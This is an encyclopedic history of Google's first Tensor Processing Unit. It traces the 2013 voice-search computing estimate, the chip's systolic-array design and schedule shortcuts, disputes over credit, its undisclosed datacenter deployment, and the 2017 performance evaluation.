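# Origins of Google's Tensor Processing Unit program, 2013 to 2016

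## The 2013 estimate that voice search could double Google's computing needs

The Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is a chip that Google designed to run neural networks in its own datacenters. Google began using the first version, TPU v1, in 2015 and announced it in May 2016. Google's engineers trace the project to a 2013 estimate that the company would need roughly twice its computing capacity if people used voice search for about three minutes a day. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from current and former Google employees. Their accounts, given after the chip had already worked, agree on the three-minute figure but on few other details.

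### Neural networks and the chips that run them

A neural network consists of layers of artificial neurons. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), Google's technical paper on TPU v1, defines an artificial neuron as a nonlinear function of a weighted sum of its inputs. One such function is max(0, value), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. For example, if a neuron has inputs 2 and 3 and weights 1 and 0.5, the weighted sum is 3.5 and the neuron outputs 3.5. If the weights are 0.5 and −1, the sum is −2 and the neuron outputs 0. The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next, and a network with more than a few layers is called "deep".

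Computing a whole layer means multiplying a matrix of weights by a list of inputs, so the work is mostly multiplication and addition. The networks that Jouppi and colleagues measured had 5 million to 100 million weights each, so they required a very large number of these operations.

Those weights come from training, during which software adjusts them to fit examples, such as recordings paired with correct transcripts. During inference, the trained network answers users' requests. Developers decide how much training to do, but a company's cost of inference rises with every new user and every extra minute of use. Inference also has to be quick, because someone is usually waiting. A chip can handle requests more efficiently in a batch, because it fetches each weight from memory once and reuses it for the whole batch, but the first request cannot wait long for the batch to fill.

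Four kinds of chip could do this work. A CPU, the general-purpose processor in an ordinary server, can run any program. *TPU transformation* (Gartenberg, 2024), a retrospective on Google's own site, describes it as a jack-of-all-trades. A GPU was designed for graphics, but its many parallel units also suit neural networks. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. An ASIC is "built from the ground up for a particular task", as Wired's article *Google's TPU Chip Helped It Avoid Building Dozens of New Data Centers* (2017) puts it. Its designers can leave out everything the task does not need, but they cannot change its circuits after manufacture.

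Training a neural network normally uses floating-point numbers, which carry many digits of precision, but 8-bit integers are usually good enough for inference. Converting the network to these integers is called quantization. The New York Times' *The Great A.I. Awakening* (2016) illustrated the idea with a chip that calculates 12 times 54 instead of 12.246 times 54.392. The result is about 3% too low, an error that a network can generally tolerate. According to Jouppi and colleagues, 8-bit integer multiplication can take a sixth of the energy and a sixth of the chip area of 16-bit floating-point multiplication, and 8-bit integer addition can take 1/13 of the energy and 1/38 of the area of its floating-point equivalent.

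### Why Google said no in 2006

Jouppi and colleagues recall that Google's engineers discussed putting GPUs, FPGAs or custom ASICs into the datacenters as early as 2006, long before voice search made the need pressing, but decided against it. Few applications could have used such chips, and those few could run "virtually for free" on the excess capacity of Google's large datacenters.

This was a sensible argument at the time. A company that builds enough servers for its busy periods has idle ones the rest of the day, and running extra work on them costs little beyond electricity. The savings from a special chip would have had to cover its design, manufacture and software, while Google had already paid for the servers. Jeff Dean, an engineer who co-founded Google Brain, the company's neural-network research group, also told The New York Times that specialized chips are normally a bad idea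 because they usually speed up only one thing.

According to a 2017 Google explainer, the company considered an ASIC specifically for neural networks in 2006. The technical paper describes a broader discussion of all three kinds of chip and does not name the applications. It is probably the safer source, but it too was published eleven years later and cites no document from 2006.

Speech recognition looked likely to use up Google's spare computing capacity. Deep neural networks cut word error rates, the share of words a system gets wrong, by 30% compared with older methods. Jouppi and colleagues call this the biggest gain in 20 years. The 30% is relative, so a system that used to get 20 words in every 100 wrong would now get about 14 wrong. The New York Times reported that Google Brain's speech team got its improvement in the group's first year or so by replacing only part of the old system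 with a neural network.

Dean explained what happened next most fully in a talk to students, available as a machine-made transcript, *Stanford AI Club* (2025). Google had just built, but not yet released, a speech model with a much lower error rate than the one in service. Dean reasoned that if speech recognition got a lot better, people would use it more. The new model also needed more computing for each second of speech, so Google's computing needs would rise for both reasons.

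Jonathan Ross, an engineer on the TPU who later founded the chip company Groq, claims in the interview *Conversation with Groq CEO Jonathan Ross* that the new model transcribed speech better than humans and that Google could not afford to release it. Dean agrees about the cost, but he compared the model only with Google's existing system, and a 30% fall in errors does not show that it transcribed better than people.

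### One estimate, several versions

The earliest known account to credit Dean with the estimate appeared in The New York Times in December 2016, before the technical paper came out. According to the article, he did some back-of-the-envelope calculations and told Google's executives in a two-slide presentation that if everyone spoke to their Android phone for three minutes a day, the company would have to "double or triple" its computing footprint around the world.

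Four months later, the paper did not attribute the estimate to anyone, although Dean is one of its more than 70 authors. It refers only to "a projection" from 2013 in which people use voice search for three minutes a day and Google's datacenters have to double. Norman Jouppi, the paper's first author, told the same story on the company's blog that April without mentioning Dean. The omission probably means little. Dean has since said in the *Stanford AI Club* talk that he did the calculation, and Ross, who no longer works for Google, credits him too and also remembers two slides. He says the first slide stated that machine learning worked and the second that Google could not afford it.

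The size of the increase is less settled. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) presented *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, a set of slides with almost the same title as the paper, at the chip-design conference Hot Chips in August 2017. The slides put the requirement at two to three times Google's whole fleet if it used only CPUs. Cutress (2017), in *Hot Chips*, a live blog of that talk, also gave two to three times the current total CPU performance, but with everyone speaking for two to three minutes. The slides give only three minutes, so his range may be a slip from typing during the talk.

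| Date | Account | Who talks, and for how long each day | What Google would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | The New York Times | Everyone with an Android phone, 3 minutes | Double or triple its computing footprint |
| April 2017 | Jouppi and colleagues, paper | People using voice search, 3 minutes | Double its datacenters |
| August 2017 | Jouppi and colleagues, slides | Users speaking to phones, 3 minutes | Two to three times the whole fleet |
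| July 2024 | Gartenberg, interviewing Dean | Hundreds of millions of people, 3 minutes | Double its computers |
| November 2025 | *Stanford AI Club*, talk by Dean | 100 million people, 3 minutes | Double its computers |

Loose wording may explain part of the disagreement. Dean told Gartenberg that the speech work would take "basically all the compute power that Google had deployed", so Google would need twice as many computers, or one extra fleet. "Double or triple" means one or two extra fleets. Cutress's note, read literally, means that speech alone would take two or three fleets, on top of the one already busy with other work. An engineer could switch between these versions in conversation without noticing, but the largest would require three times as much new equipment as the smallest.

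The accounts also use different units. Dean counted computers, while Jouppi (2017), in *Quantifying the performance of the TPU, our first machine learning chip*, wrote that Google would have had to double its number of data centers. Ross recalled that the expansion would have taken 20 to 40 more data centers at about $1 billion each, or $20 billion to $40 billion in total. If those figures correspond to doubling and tripling, Google already had about 20 data centers, but The New York Times counted 13 in 2016. Ross may have counted buildings while the newspaper counted sites, or he may have rounded up generously. His dollar figure is a recollection from someone who now sells chips for inference, so it isn't reliable as a budget figure.

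The participants also date the problem differently. The paper and the slides give 2013, as do Computerworld and The Next Platform's *First In-Depth Look at Google's TPU Architecture*, which in April 2017 placed Google's realization four years earlier. Yet Jouppi wrote that same month that the need for TPUs emerged "about six years ago", which would be 2011, and Ross starts his story in 2012. These dates could all be right. Jouppi was describing when Google began using computationally demanding deep-learning models in more and more products, and concern could have grown for two years before anyone estimated how much computing capacity they would require. None of the accounts dates Dean's presentation to the executives.

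### What the arithmetic leaves out

A worked example, which is not a reconstruction of Dean's calculation, shows how much the result depends on numbers missing from every version. His figures of 100 million people speaking for three minutes a day give 300 million minutes of speech daily. A day has 1,440 minutes, so Google would have to process an average of about 208,000 streams of speech at once.

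Two further numbers turn streams into hardware:

processors needed = average streams × peak factor × processors per stream

The peak factor is the ratio of peak load to average load. People talk to their phones when they are awake and expect an immediate answer, so Google could not have delayed the work until the servers were less busy. The number of processors needed per stream depends on the size of the network and how efficiently a CPU runs it.

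If the busiest moment is twice the average and one processor can handle ten streams, Google needs about 42,000 processors. If the peak is four times the average and each stream needs five processors, Google needs about 4.2 million, a hundred times as many for the same 100 million people and three minutes. For a company with a million processors (again an invented figure), the first case would expand the fleet by 4% and the second would more than quintuple it. The fleet would exactly double if the peak-to-average ratio multiplied by the number of processors per stream equaled 4.8, for instance with a peak of 2.4 times the average and two processors per stream.

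The number of processors needed per stream can vary a good deal, even for one network on one chip. In a test on the Hot Chips slides, a 2015 Intel CPU ran one of Google's networks 5,482 times a second in batches of 16, with 99% of responses arriving within 7.2 milliseconds. In batches of 64, it ran the network 13,194 times a second, but the 99th-percentile response time rose to 21.3 milliseconds. Accepting the longer wait therefore reduced the number of CPUs required by a factor of 2.4. The network may not have been a speech model, but speech has the same trade-off.

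Nobody outside Google can rerun the estimate, because none of the accounts includes the peak load, the number of processors per stream or the size of the fleet in 2013, and Google does not appear to have published these figures elsewhere.

Dean's accounts also differ on the number of users. With 300 million people, one possible reading of "hundreds of millions", the average rises to 625,000 streams. With a billion, it is about 2.1 million. In both his 2024 interview and his 2025 talk, Dean concluded that computing needs would double, though he assumed at least twice as many users in the interview. Both accounts can be right only if one of the unstated inputs also changed. More likely, he remembered the doubling but not the number of users. At Stanford he described his inputs as "random numbers pulled out of my head".

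### A scenario for planning

Dean was asking what would happen if a better product caught on, not forecasting demand, so that remark is not damning. Jouppi called the three minutes a "scenario". The Hot Chips slides used the same word and listed it under preparing for a "success-disaster", Google slang for a product with more demand than the company can supply. According to Cutress, the speaker described the TPU as an investment for when the performance would be needed, which suggests that it was not yet needed in 2013.

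None of the accounts gives a probability for the scenario or reports that users ever reached three minutes a day. Retellings tend to treat the projected demand as certain. Wired's headline, for example, credits the chip with saving Google from building dozens of data centers.

The estimate did not have to be accurate to be useful for planning. The computing required scales with the minutes of speech, so if people had talked for one minute a day and the rest of Dean's version had held, Google would still have needed a third more computers for a single feature. The risks were also unequal. If Google prepared and the users never came, it would lose the money spent on a chip project, but it could still use the chips for other neural networks. If the users came and Google had only CPUs, it would have to pay for another fleet of computers or leave its best speech model unused.

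The estimate compared the scenario with a CPU fleet, so it was an argument against meeting the demand with more CPUs, but it did not establish what to use instead. GPUs were already on sale, and Google bought them for training. For inference, it started work on an ASIC, aiming to improve cost-performance tenfold over GPUs.

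## Designing and building the first chip in 15 months

Jouppi and colleagues write that Google's engineers started the project on FPGAs but dropped them because the GPUs of the time were faster. An ASIC looked likely to match or beat a GPU's speed while using much less power. Jouppi told The Next Platform that people choose FPGAs because they are easy to change, but get much lower performance and performance per watt than with an ASIC.

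Microsoft instead used FPGAs in its Catapult system, which it deployed in datacenters in 2015, the same year as the TPU. According to Jouppi and colleagues, Catapult's chip had 3,926 multipliers running at 200 MHz, while TPU v1 had 65,536 running at 700 MHz. At peak, the TPU could do 58 times as many multiplications per second, using about 40 watts to Catapult's 25. The comparison slightly favors the TPU because it multiplied 8-bit numbers and Catapult 18-bit ones, but that difference accounts for much less than a factor of 58. Microsoft could, however, also use its FPGAs for web search, compression or networking.

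Google could also have used GPUs for inference, and it soon owned many of them. When Alex Krizhevsky, who had built the influential image-recognition network AlexNet, joined Google in 2013, he found that its neural networks ran on CPUs. He bought a GPU machine at a local electronics store and set it up in a closet near his desk. The Chip Letter's *Google's First Tensor Processing Unit*, a history of the project, takes this story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* and reports that Google bought 40,000 Nvidia GPUs in 2014 for around $130 million, or about $3,250 each. 3M Inside Angle, a company blog, adds that researchers asked for the GPUs that spring and that management balked at first. The two accounts of the purchase are probably not independent, since both seem to draw on Metz's book.

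Those GPUs were for training. Jouppi and colleagues argue that GPUs are less suited to inference because they get their speed from working on thousands of things at once, while a user is waiting for one answer. This was probably not the deciding argument at first, because in 2014 some people at Google still expected that most services could wait for large batches. Their paper says Google justified building an ASIC by its performance per watt, counting only the accelerator's power and not the rest of the server's. The Chip Letter suggests that Google also wanted to avoid depending on Nvidia, which is plausible, but the article quotes nobody at Google about this.

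*An in-depth look at Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU)* (Sato and Young, 2017) notes that an ASIC usually takes several years to develop. This may explain the tenfold goal, because GPUs would improve in the meantime and a chip designed to be only twice as good might have had no advantage by the time it was ready. *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2018) repeats the goal without mentioning GPUs, but does not contradict the technical paper's more specific comparison with them.

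### How the chip works

An ASIC's circuits can't be changed once it is made, and in 2013 nobody knew what neural networks would look like a few years later. In *ML*, his slides for a talk, Jouppi (2024) recalled proposing a hardwired unit for convolutions, which image-recognition networks use to apply the same weights to one patch of a picture after another. The idea lasted a day, because convolutions kept changing in size. He concluded that giving up the last 10–20% of optimization was better than building a chip that would be obsolete after a year. The team built TPU v1 around matrix multiplication, which all of Google's main types of neural network needed.

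Before a network runs on the chip, software quantizes it. Sato and Young explain that the software sets a minimum and a maximum and approximates every number between them with one of the 256 values of an 8-bit integer. If the weights range from −1 to 1, for example, the available values are about 0.008 apart, and a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.498. Quantization shrank Inception, an image-recognition network, from 91 MB to 23 MB. The chip could also handle 16-bit weights or 16-bit inputs at half speed, or both at quarter speed.

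Arithmetic on numbers this small uses very little energy. When a CPU multiplies matrices, most of the energy goes into control logic and moving numbers in and out of memory (Jouppi, 2025, *Architectures for the AI Era*). The team therefore used a systolic array, a grid of simple arithmetic units that pass numbers to their neighbors instead of returning them to memory. The Chip Letter traces the idea to a 1978 paper by H. T. Kung and Charles Leiserson of Carnegie Mellon University, who compared the flow of data to the pumping of a heart. According to Jouppi's slides, the array reuses each number it fetches more than 100 times and cuts the energy overhead per calculation by more than a factor of ten.

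A grid of two rows and two columns shows how this works. Suppose a layer has two inputs, 2 and 3, and two neurons. Neuron A has weights 4 and 1, so its weighted sum is 2 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 11. Neuron B has weights 2 and −1, so its sum is 2 × 2 + 3 × (−1) = 1. The chip first loads the four weights into the four cells, with one column per neuron and one row per input, and leaves them there. The inputs then move from left to right and the partial sums from top to bottom, one cell per cycle.

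| Cycle | Column for neuron A | Column for neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top cell: 2 × 4 = 8 | Idle |
| 2 | Bottom cell: 8 + 3 × 1 = 11, finished | Top cell: 2 × 2 = 4 |
| 3 | Free for the next request | Bottom cell: 4 + 3 × (−1) = 1, finished |

The next request's first input can enter the top left cell in cycle 2, so a full grid completes one request per cycle. The chip reads each input from memory only once, even though both neurons use it.

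TPU v1's grid has 256 rows and 256 columns, so each input serves up to 256 neurons. Each weight stays in place for a whole batch. Software cuts larger matrices into tiles of 256 by 256. One of Google's networks used a 600 by 600 matrix, which needs nine tiles and takes 18 microseconds. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that a 512 by 512 grid would be slower on this network, because it would need only four tiles but take four times as long over each, for a total of 32 microseconds.

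Memory chips on the same card as the TPU hold up to 8 GiB of weights. The grid uses one tile of weights while the next one loads, which takes 256 cycles. Finished sums leave the bottom of the grid and collect in 4 MiB of on-chip memory called accumulators. Another unit then applies the nonlinear function, such as max(0, value), and writes the results to the Unified Buffer, a 24 MiB on-chip memory. The next layer takes its inputs from there, so the chip can usually run a whole network without sending intermediate results elsewhere.

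TPU v1 does not fetch its own program. The CPU of the server that houses it, known as the host, sends it instructions over PCIe, a standard connection for plug-in cards. The chip has about a dozen instructions, and five do most of the work:

1. Read Host Memory copies a batch of inputs from the server to the Unified Buffer.
2. Read Weights fetches weights from the card's memory chips.
3. MatrixMultiply/Convolve passes the inputs through the grid and collects the sums.
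4. Activate applies the nonlinear function and writes the results to the Unified Buffer.
5. Write Host Memory returns the final results to the server.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat for each layer. A single instruction can keep part of the chip busy for thousands of cycles, so the host does not need to send many instructions over the relatively slow connection.

The chip's peak speed follows from the size of the grid and the clock. Each unit can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle, which count as two operations:

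65,536 units × 700,000,000 cycles per second × 2 operations = 91,750,400,000,000 operations per second

Google rounds the TPU's peak speed to 92 trillion operations per second. Nvidia's K80, a GPU card that Google used at the time, has two processors, each with a peak of 2.8 trillion floating-point operations per second as Google ran them. The TPU reaches its peak only if every unit has useful work in every cycle. Most of Google's networks fell far short of that, mainly because weights arrived too slowly from memory.

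The team made room for so many units by leaving out features that take up much of the area of CPUs and GPUs, such as caches, which keep recently used data close at hand, and speculative prefetching, which fetches data before a program needs it. These features raise average speed but make it harder to guarantee a response time. Control logic takes up only 2% of TPU v1. The chip is less than half the size of the Intel CPU that Google compared it with. Sato and Young use a rule of thumb that a chip's cost rises with the cube of its area, so halving the area would cut the cost to about an eighth. The rule covers only manufacturing, and Google also had to pay for the design.

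### Shortcuts and their costs

Jouppi and colleagues attribute several of the chip's limitations to the schedule. The table also includes the 28 nm manufacturing process, but the claim that it saved time is an inference from the age of the process. "28 nm" refers to a generation of chip manufacturing, and smaller numbers mean newer generations.

| Choice | How it saved time | What it cost |
|---|---|---|
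| 28 nm process | Manufacturers already had experience with it | Lower performance per watt than a newer process would allow |
| 700 MHz clock | Engineers spent less time optimizing circuits | A clock up to 50% faster |
| Card that fits a disk slot | Google could plug it into existing servers | Inputs, results and instructions all had to cross the PCIe connection |
| DDR3 memory for weights | No need to design an interface for faster memory | Less than a fifth of the bandwidth possible with the K80's type of memory |
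| No support for sparse networks | A simpler grid | Wasted multiplications by zero |
| Few power-saving features | Less to design | 88% of full power at 10% load |

Some of these shortcuts had little effect on performance. TPU v1 was a 28 nm chip, as was the K80, the GPU it had to beat. Only the Intel CPU used a more advanced process, at 22 nm, although The Chip Letter's second article on the TPU states that both did. The modest clock also mattered little, since average performance hardly changed when Jouppi and colleagues modeled a chip with a 50% faster clock and the same memory.

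Of the shortcuts taken to save time, the choice of memory reduced performance the most. The paper estimates that GDDR5, the type of memory used in the K80, would have roughly tripled performance while adding about 10 watts per chip. The chip would have needed to be about 10% larger, though a smaller Unified Buffer could have recovered that area. Even with more time, Google would not necessarily have chosen the fastest memory available. Jouppi told The Next Platform that high-bandwidth memory, a more advanced type, "might be a little extreme" for inference. He explained that Google has to answer a voice search from Singapore in a datacenter there, so it needed something cheap and low-power that it could install in many places.

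A sparse network has many weights or inputs equal to zero, and multiplying by zero is wasted work. The engineers saw that the chip could skip these multiplications, but they had no time to add that feature. Jouppi and colleagues cite Cnvlutin, a later research design, whose creators found that 44% of the inputs to its multiplications were zero. Skipping them improved performance by an average of 1.4 times.

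The TPU's lack of power-saving features mattered because servers are rarely fully busy. In a test on one image network, the TPU used 88% of its full power at 10% load, compared with 66% for the K80 and 56% for Google's CPU. The TPU still used the least power of the three.

The team also chose a large Unified Buffer, 24 MiB, partly to save time by making the compiler, which translates networks into TPU instructions, easier to write. Engineers finished a better program for allocating the buffer's space 18 months after deployment. With it, the largest of six important applications needed only 14 MiB.

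The schedule also depended on getting the chip right the first time. Jouppi told The Next Platform that Google shipped the first silicon "with no bug fixes or mask changes". Masks are the patterns manufacturers use to print circuits, and a serious mistake would have required new ones and another round of manufacturing. The simple design must have helped, but Google was still hiring the team while it built the chip, including the people who were supposed to check the design for errors.

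### Dating the 15 months

Jouppi and colleagues write that Google designed, verified, built and deployed the chip in 15 months, but they do not give the first or last month. According to Jouppi's slides from 2024 and 2025, the project started in late 2013 and the chip was being manufactured in late 2014. Fifteen months from late 2013 is the first quarter of 2015, which agrees with The Chip Letter's account that the chip was first deployed in early 2015.

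*A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks* points to a slightly later date. According to the article, Nvidia announced the K80 in November 2014, six months before Google deployed the TPU. That would put deployment at about May 2015 and the start of the project, 15 months earlier, at about February 2014. Deployment can't have been much later than May 2015, because Jouppi (2016) wrote in *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip* on May 18, 2016 that Google had been running TPUs in its datacenters for more than a year.

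The gap is small enough that rounding could explain it. Deployment also takes time, so the first chips may have entered service in the first quarter and larger numbers by May. Some participants may also count the FPGA trial and early brainstorming as part of the project, while others start with the ASIC design. A start in late 2013 and first use in early 2015 fit most of the evidence.

Jouppi also reported in 2016 that the team went from first tested silicon to applications running at speed in the datacenters within 22 days. Those days followed about a year of design and the time spent on manufacturing. To prepare, the engineers had made the TPU's software compatible with existing software for CPUs and GPUs, so that developers could move their applications over quickly.

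Fifteen months was fast even by Google's later standards. In his 2024 slides, Jouppi allowed more than a year to design a chip and more than a year after that to deploy it.

### Who built it

The acknowledgements in the 2017 paper are the best evidence for who did what. They list Jouppi as senior architect of the whole project, and Luiz Barroso and James Laudon as having helped to start it. Jouppi had been one of the chief architects of MIPS, an influential processor design. According to The Chip Letter, he joined after talking to Jeff Dean at a conference. The Next Platform reports that Google was already considering several options for an inference chip when he arrived.

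Jonathan Ross has a claim to credit for the earlier work. He told the podcast Modern CTO that he started building an FPGA accelerator as a "20% project", Google's term for work employees do on their own ideas in a fifth of their time. Social Capital's *The future of AI compute* adds that Ross was working on advertising in New York when he overheard the speech recognition team complaining that it lacked computing power. He got a budget and worked on the accelerator at night. His EE Times biography, *Jonathan Ross*, also credits him with designing and implementing the core elements of the original chip. An interview page from July 2026, *Leaving Google, Founding Groq & Building the Future of AI*, calls Ross, who now works for Nvidia, the inventor of the TPU.

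Much of this comes from Ross himself or from people with a stake in his success. Social Capital's account, for example, is by an investor in his company, Groq. But in the technical paper, Jouppi and colleagues confirm that the project began with FPGAs. For details of the chip, they cite six documents from 2015, four of them under Ross's name. He clearly had an important part in the design, but calling him the chip's inventor overstates his role, because it had a different senior architect and dozens of other engineers worked on it.

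Some histories also name Amir Salek as the project's leader. *Tensor Processing Unit*, a copy of Wikipedia's article, says that Google recruited him in 2013 to build up its ability to make custom chips and that he led development of the first TPU. He co-wrote the 2017 paper, which does not describe his role. The claims about Salek, Jouppi and Ross can all be true if Salek ran the chip group, Jouppi was responsible for the architecture and Ross had started the FPGA work. Without naming any of them, Gartenberg similarly describes a team that was already exploring custom chips and brought in people from Google's machine-learning teams.

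Google had never produced its own processor, so it also needed outside help. The Chip Letter says its partner was LSI Corporation, now part of Broadcom, which could prepare Google's design for manufacturing. Its second article names the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC as the manufacturer. Google's technical papers mention the 28 nm process but neither company, so both names come from a secondary history.

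That history wrongly lists David Patterson, a pioneer of processor design, among the recruits to the TPU team. According to the 2017 paper's acknowledgements, Patterson joined Google in 2016 and is the only author who did not work on the TPU. He was one of four people who did most of the paper's evaluation of the finished chip.

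## Undisclosed use in Google's datacenters from 2015

Andy Swing, a principal engineer on Google's machine-learning hardware, told Gartenberg in 2024 that the team had expected to build fewer than 10,000 of the first TPU and eventually built more than 100,000. Google's tests used four chips per server, and at that ratio 100,000 chips would fill 25,000 servers. Swing gave no dates, so it isn't clear how many were running before Google announced the chip in May 2016.

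His figure is from memory, but research at DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, makes it easier to believe. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report using 5,000 first-generation TPUs to generate practice games for AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). This one project therefore had more than half as many chips as Google had once expected to build in total.

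Google told the public nothing about the chip for about a year. According to Data Center Knowledge's *Google Has Built Its Own Custom Chip for AI Servers* (2016), the May announcement was the first time the company had shared any information about the hardware behind its AI. Some of the software was already public. Bloomberg had written in October 2015 about RankBrain, a neural network that ran on TPUs and helps rank search results.

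### What the chips ran

In his 2016 announcement, Jouppi said that RankBrain, Street View and the Go program AlphaGo used the chip. In April 2017, he wrote that TPUs helped process every search query and also served Image Search, Google Photos, Google Translate and the Cloud Vision API, which lets other companies use Google's image recognition. Swing also named advertising, speech projects and some work on self-driving cars as uses.

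The only figures for how Google divided the chips among applications are from July 2016. Jouppi and colleagues give them by type of network:

| Type of network | How it works | Share of deployed TPUs | Named examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron (MLP) | Each neuron uses every output of the previous layer | 61% | RankBrain |
| Long short-term memory (LSTM) | Carries information from one step of a sequence, such as a sentence, to the next | 29% | Part of Google Translate |
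| Convolutional neural network (CNN) | Applies the same weights to one patch of an image after another | 5% | Inception, AlphaGo |

These shares add up to 95%. Elsewhere the paper makes a broader claim, describing the same applications as 95% of all neural-network inference in Google's datacenters. The two claims would be equivalent only if CPUs and GPUs were doing little inference by then.

The small share of CNNs did not match their prominence in academic research. All nine papers on neural-network accelerators at the 2016 ISCA, a leading computer-architecture conference, covered CNNs, and only two mentioned any other type of network.

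Jouppi and colleagues tested six applications, two of each type, but left one MLP and one LSTM unnamed. Speech recognition, the subject of the 2013 estimate, is not among the applications they named. The unnamed LSTM could be a speech recognizer, since engineers often used LSTMs for speech at the time, but none of the accounts reports how much voice search ran on TPUs.

### AlphaGo's 48 TPUs

In March 2016, two months before Google announced the chip, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, The Economist reported that the program used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind later wrote, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, that the version that beat Lee ran on 48 TPUs spread over many machines. Their figure is the better one because they built the program. The Economist's numbers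 may be for an earlier setup, or may leave out a chip that was still secret.

The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee is now known as AlphaGo Lee. Some histories wrongly name his opponent as AlphaGo Zero, a later program that ran on four TPUs in a single machine. When DeepMind tested the two programs against each other, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0.

The earlier AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, used 176 GPUs. A chart in *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) puts AlphaGo Fan's power rating at over 40,000 watts and AlphaGo Lee's at about 10,000. AlphaGo Lee's 48 TPUs, at 75 watts each, come to only 3,600 watts, so the chart's figures are probably for whole servers. Twelve of Google's four-TPU servers, rated at 861 watts each, would total 10,332 watts.

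Jouppi wrote that the TPUs let AlphaGo "think" much faster and look farther ahead between moves. That is plausible, but the chips were not the only reason AlphaGo improved. AlphaGo Fan had an Elo rating of 3,144, and AlphaGo Lee had 3,739. A 200-point lead on that scale means winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 with a twelfth as many TPUs as AlphaGo Lee, mostly because of better software.

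### The 2017 evaluation

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with the other hardware in Google's datacenters in 2015. They ran six applications that Google used in production on a server with two 18-core Intel Haswell CPUs, testing the server alone, with eight Nvidia K80 processors, and with four TPUs. They counted each of the two processors on a K80 card as a separate chip.

Using production software made the test realistic but impossible for outsiders to repeat. Outsiders could have checked results from public networks such as AlexNet, but the authors write that these were difficult to run on production machines.

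The developers of one application, MLP0, required 99% of responses to arrive within about 7 milliseconds. This forced the CPU and GPU to use small batches:

| Chip | Batch size | 99th-percentile response | Inferences per second | Share of the chip's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haswell CPU | 16 | 7.2 ms | 5,482 | 42% |
| K80 GPU | 16 | 6.7 ms | 13,461 | 37% |
| TPU v1 | 200 | 7.0 ms | 225,000 | 80% |

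On this application the TPU was 41 times as fast as the CPU and 16.7 times as fast as the GPU. The lead over the GPU depended heavily on the response time limit. In batches of 64, the GPU reached 36,465 inferences per second with a response time of 8.3 milliseconds. The TPU's maximum was 280,000 inferences per second, at 10 milliseconds. A limit of 10 milliseconds would have cut its lead from 16.7 times to 7.7. Such a limit was plausible, because the developers of another application, LSTM1, had asked for it in 2014. They tightened it to 7 milliseconds when they moved to the TPU.

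Results varied widely across the six applications. The last column shows how often the TPU's grid of multipliers was at work.

| Application | TPU speed relative to CPU | TPU speed relative to GPU | Cycles with the grid active |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 41.0 | 16.7 | 12.7% |
| MLP1 | 18.5 | 60.0 | 10.6% |
| LSTM0 | 3.5 | 8.0 | 8.2% |
| LSTM1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 10.5% |
| CNN0 | 40.3 | 25.4 | 78.2% |
| CNN1 | 71.0 | 26.3 | 46.2% |

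The TPU's average speedup across six applications, weighted by how much Google used each, was 29.2 times over the CPU and 15.3 times over the GPU. The geometric mean, which treats all six equally, gives 14.5 and 13.2. The weighted figures are more relevant to Google, and the geometric mean to a company with a different mix of applications. Neither is useful to someone who mainly wants to run LSTM1, on which the TPU was no faster than the K80 GPU.

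Jouppi and colleagues also compared performance per watt, in two ways. "Total" counts all the power a server needs. "Incremental" subtracts the power of the host server and counts only what the accelerators add. The published figures can be reproduced from the servers' power ratings. Four TPUs, each 29.2 times as fast as a CPU, do 58.4 times the work of a server with two CPUs. The TPU server's rating is 861 watts and the CPU server's is 504, so the advantage over the CPU is:

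total: 58.4 ÷ (861 ÷ 504) ≈ 34

incremental: 58.4 ÷ ((861 − 504) ÷ 504) ≈ 83

In the table below, the lower figure in each range comes from the geometric mean and the higher one from the weighted mean.

| Performance per watt | TPU relative to CPU | TPU relative to GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 17 to 34 times | 14 to 16 times |
| Incremental | 41 to 83 times | 25 to 29 times |

When Sato and Young advertised advantages of 83 and 29 times, they used the incremental, weighted figures, the most favorable combination. The incremental method leaves out the host server's power, which makes some sense if the server would be there anyway. But with the TPUs at full load on CNN0, the host used 69% of its full power, so the total figures are a fairer measure of the power needed to run the service. Even the total figures exceed the project's goal of a tenfold improvement over GPUs, if power is a good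 stand-in for cost.

### Waiting for weights

The TPU achieved all this with its grid idle most of the time, because the card's memory was slow. Filling the grid takes 65,536 weights of one byte each, and the memory delivers 34 GB per second:

65,536 bytes ÷ 34,000,000,000 bytes per second ≈ 1.93 microseconds

Loading each set of weights takes about 1,350 cycles at 700 MHz. The grid accepts one request per cycle, so a batch of 200 keeps it busy for 200 cycles, and it then sits idle for about 1,150 cycles until the next weights arrive. It should therefore be active about 15% of the time. Jouppi and colleagues measured 12.7% for MLP0, which ran in batches of 200.

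A batch of 1,350 would have kept the grid fully busy, but MLP0 already took 10 milliseconds with a batch of 250. The designers had originally made the Unified Buffer big enough for MLPs to run in batches of up to 2,048. One of the applications driving the project was offline image processing, where no user is waiting for an answer.

The same calculation works well for MLP1 (12% predicted, 10.6% measured) but not for LSTM0, where it predicts 4.7% and the chip's counters recorded 8.2%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. LSTM0 may have used 16-bit inputs, which take the grid twice as long to process and would raise the prediction to 9.5%.

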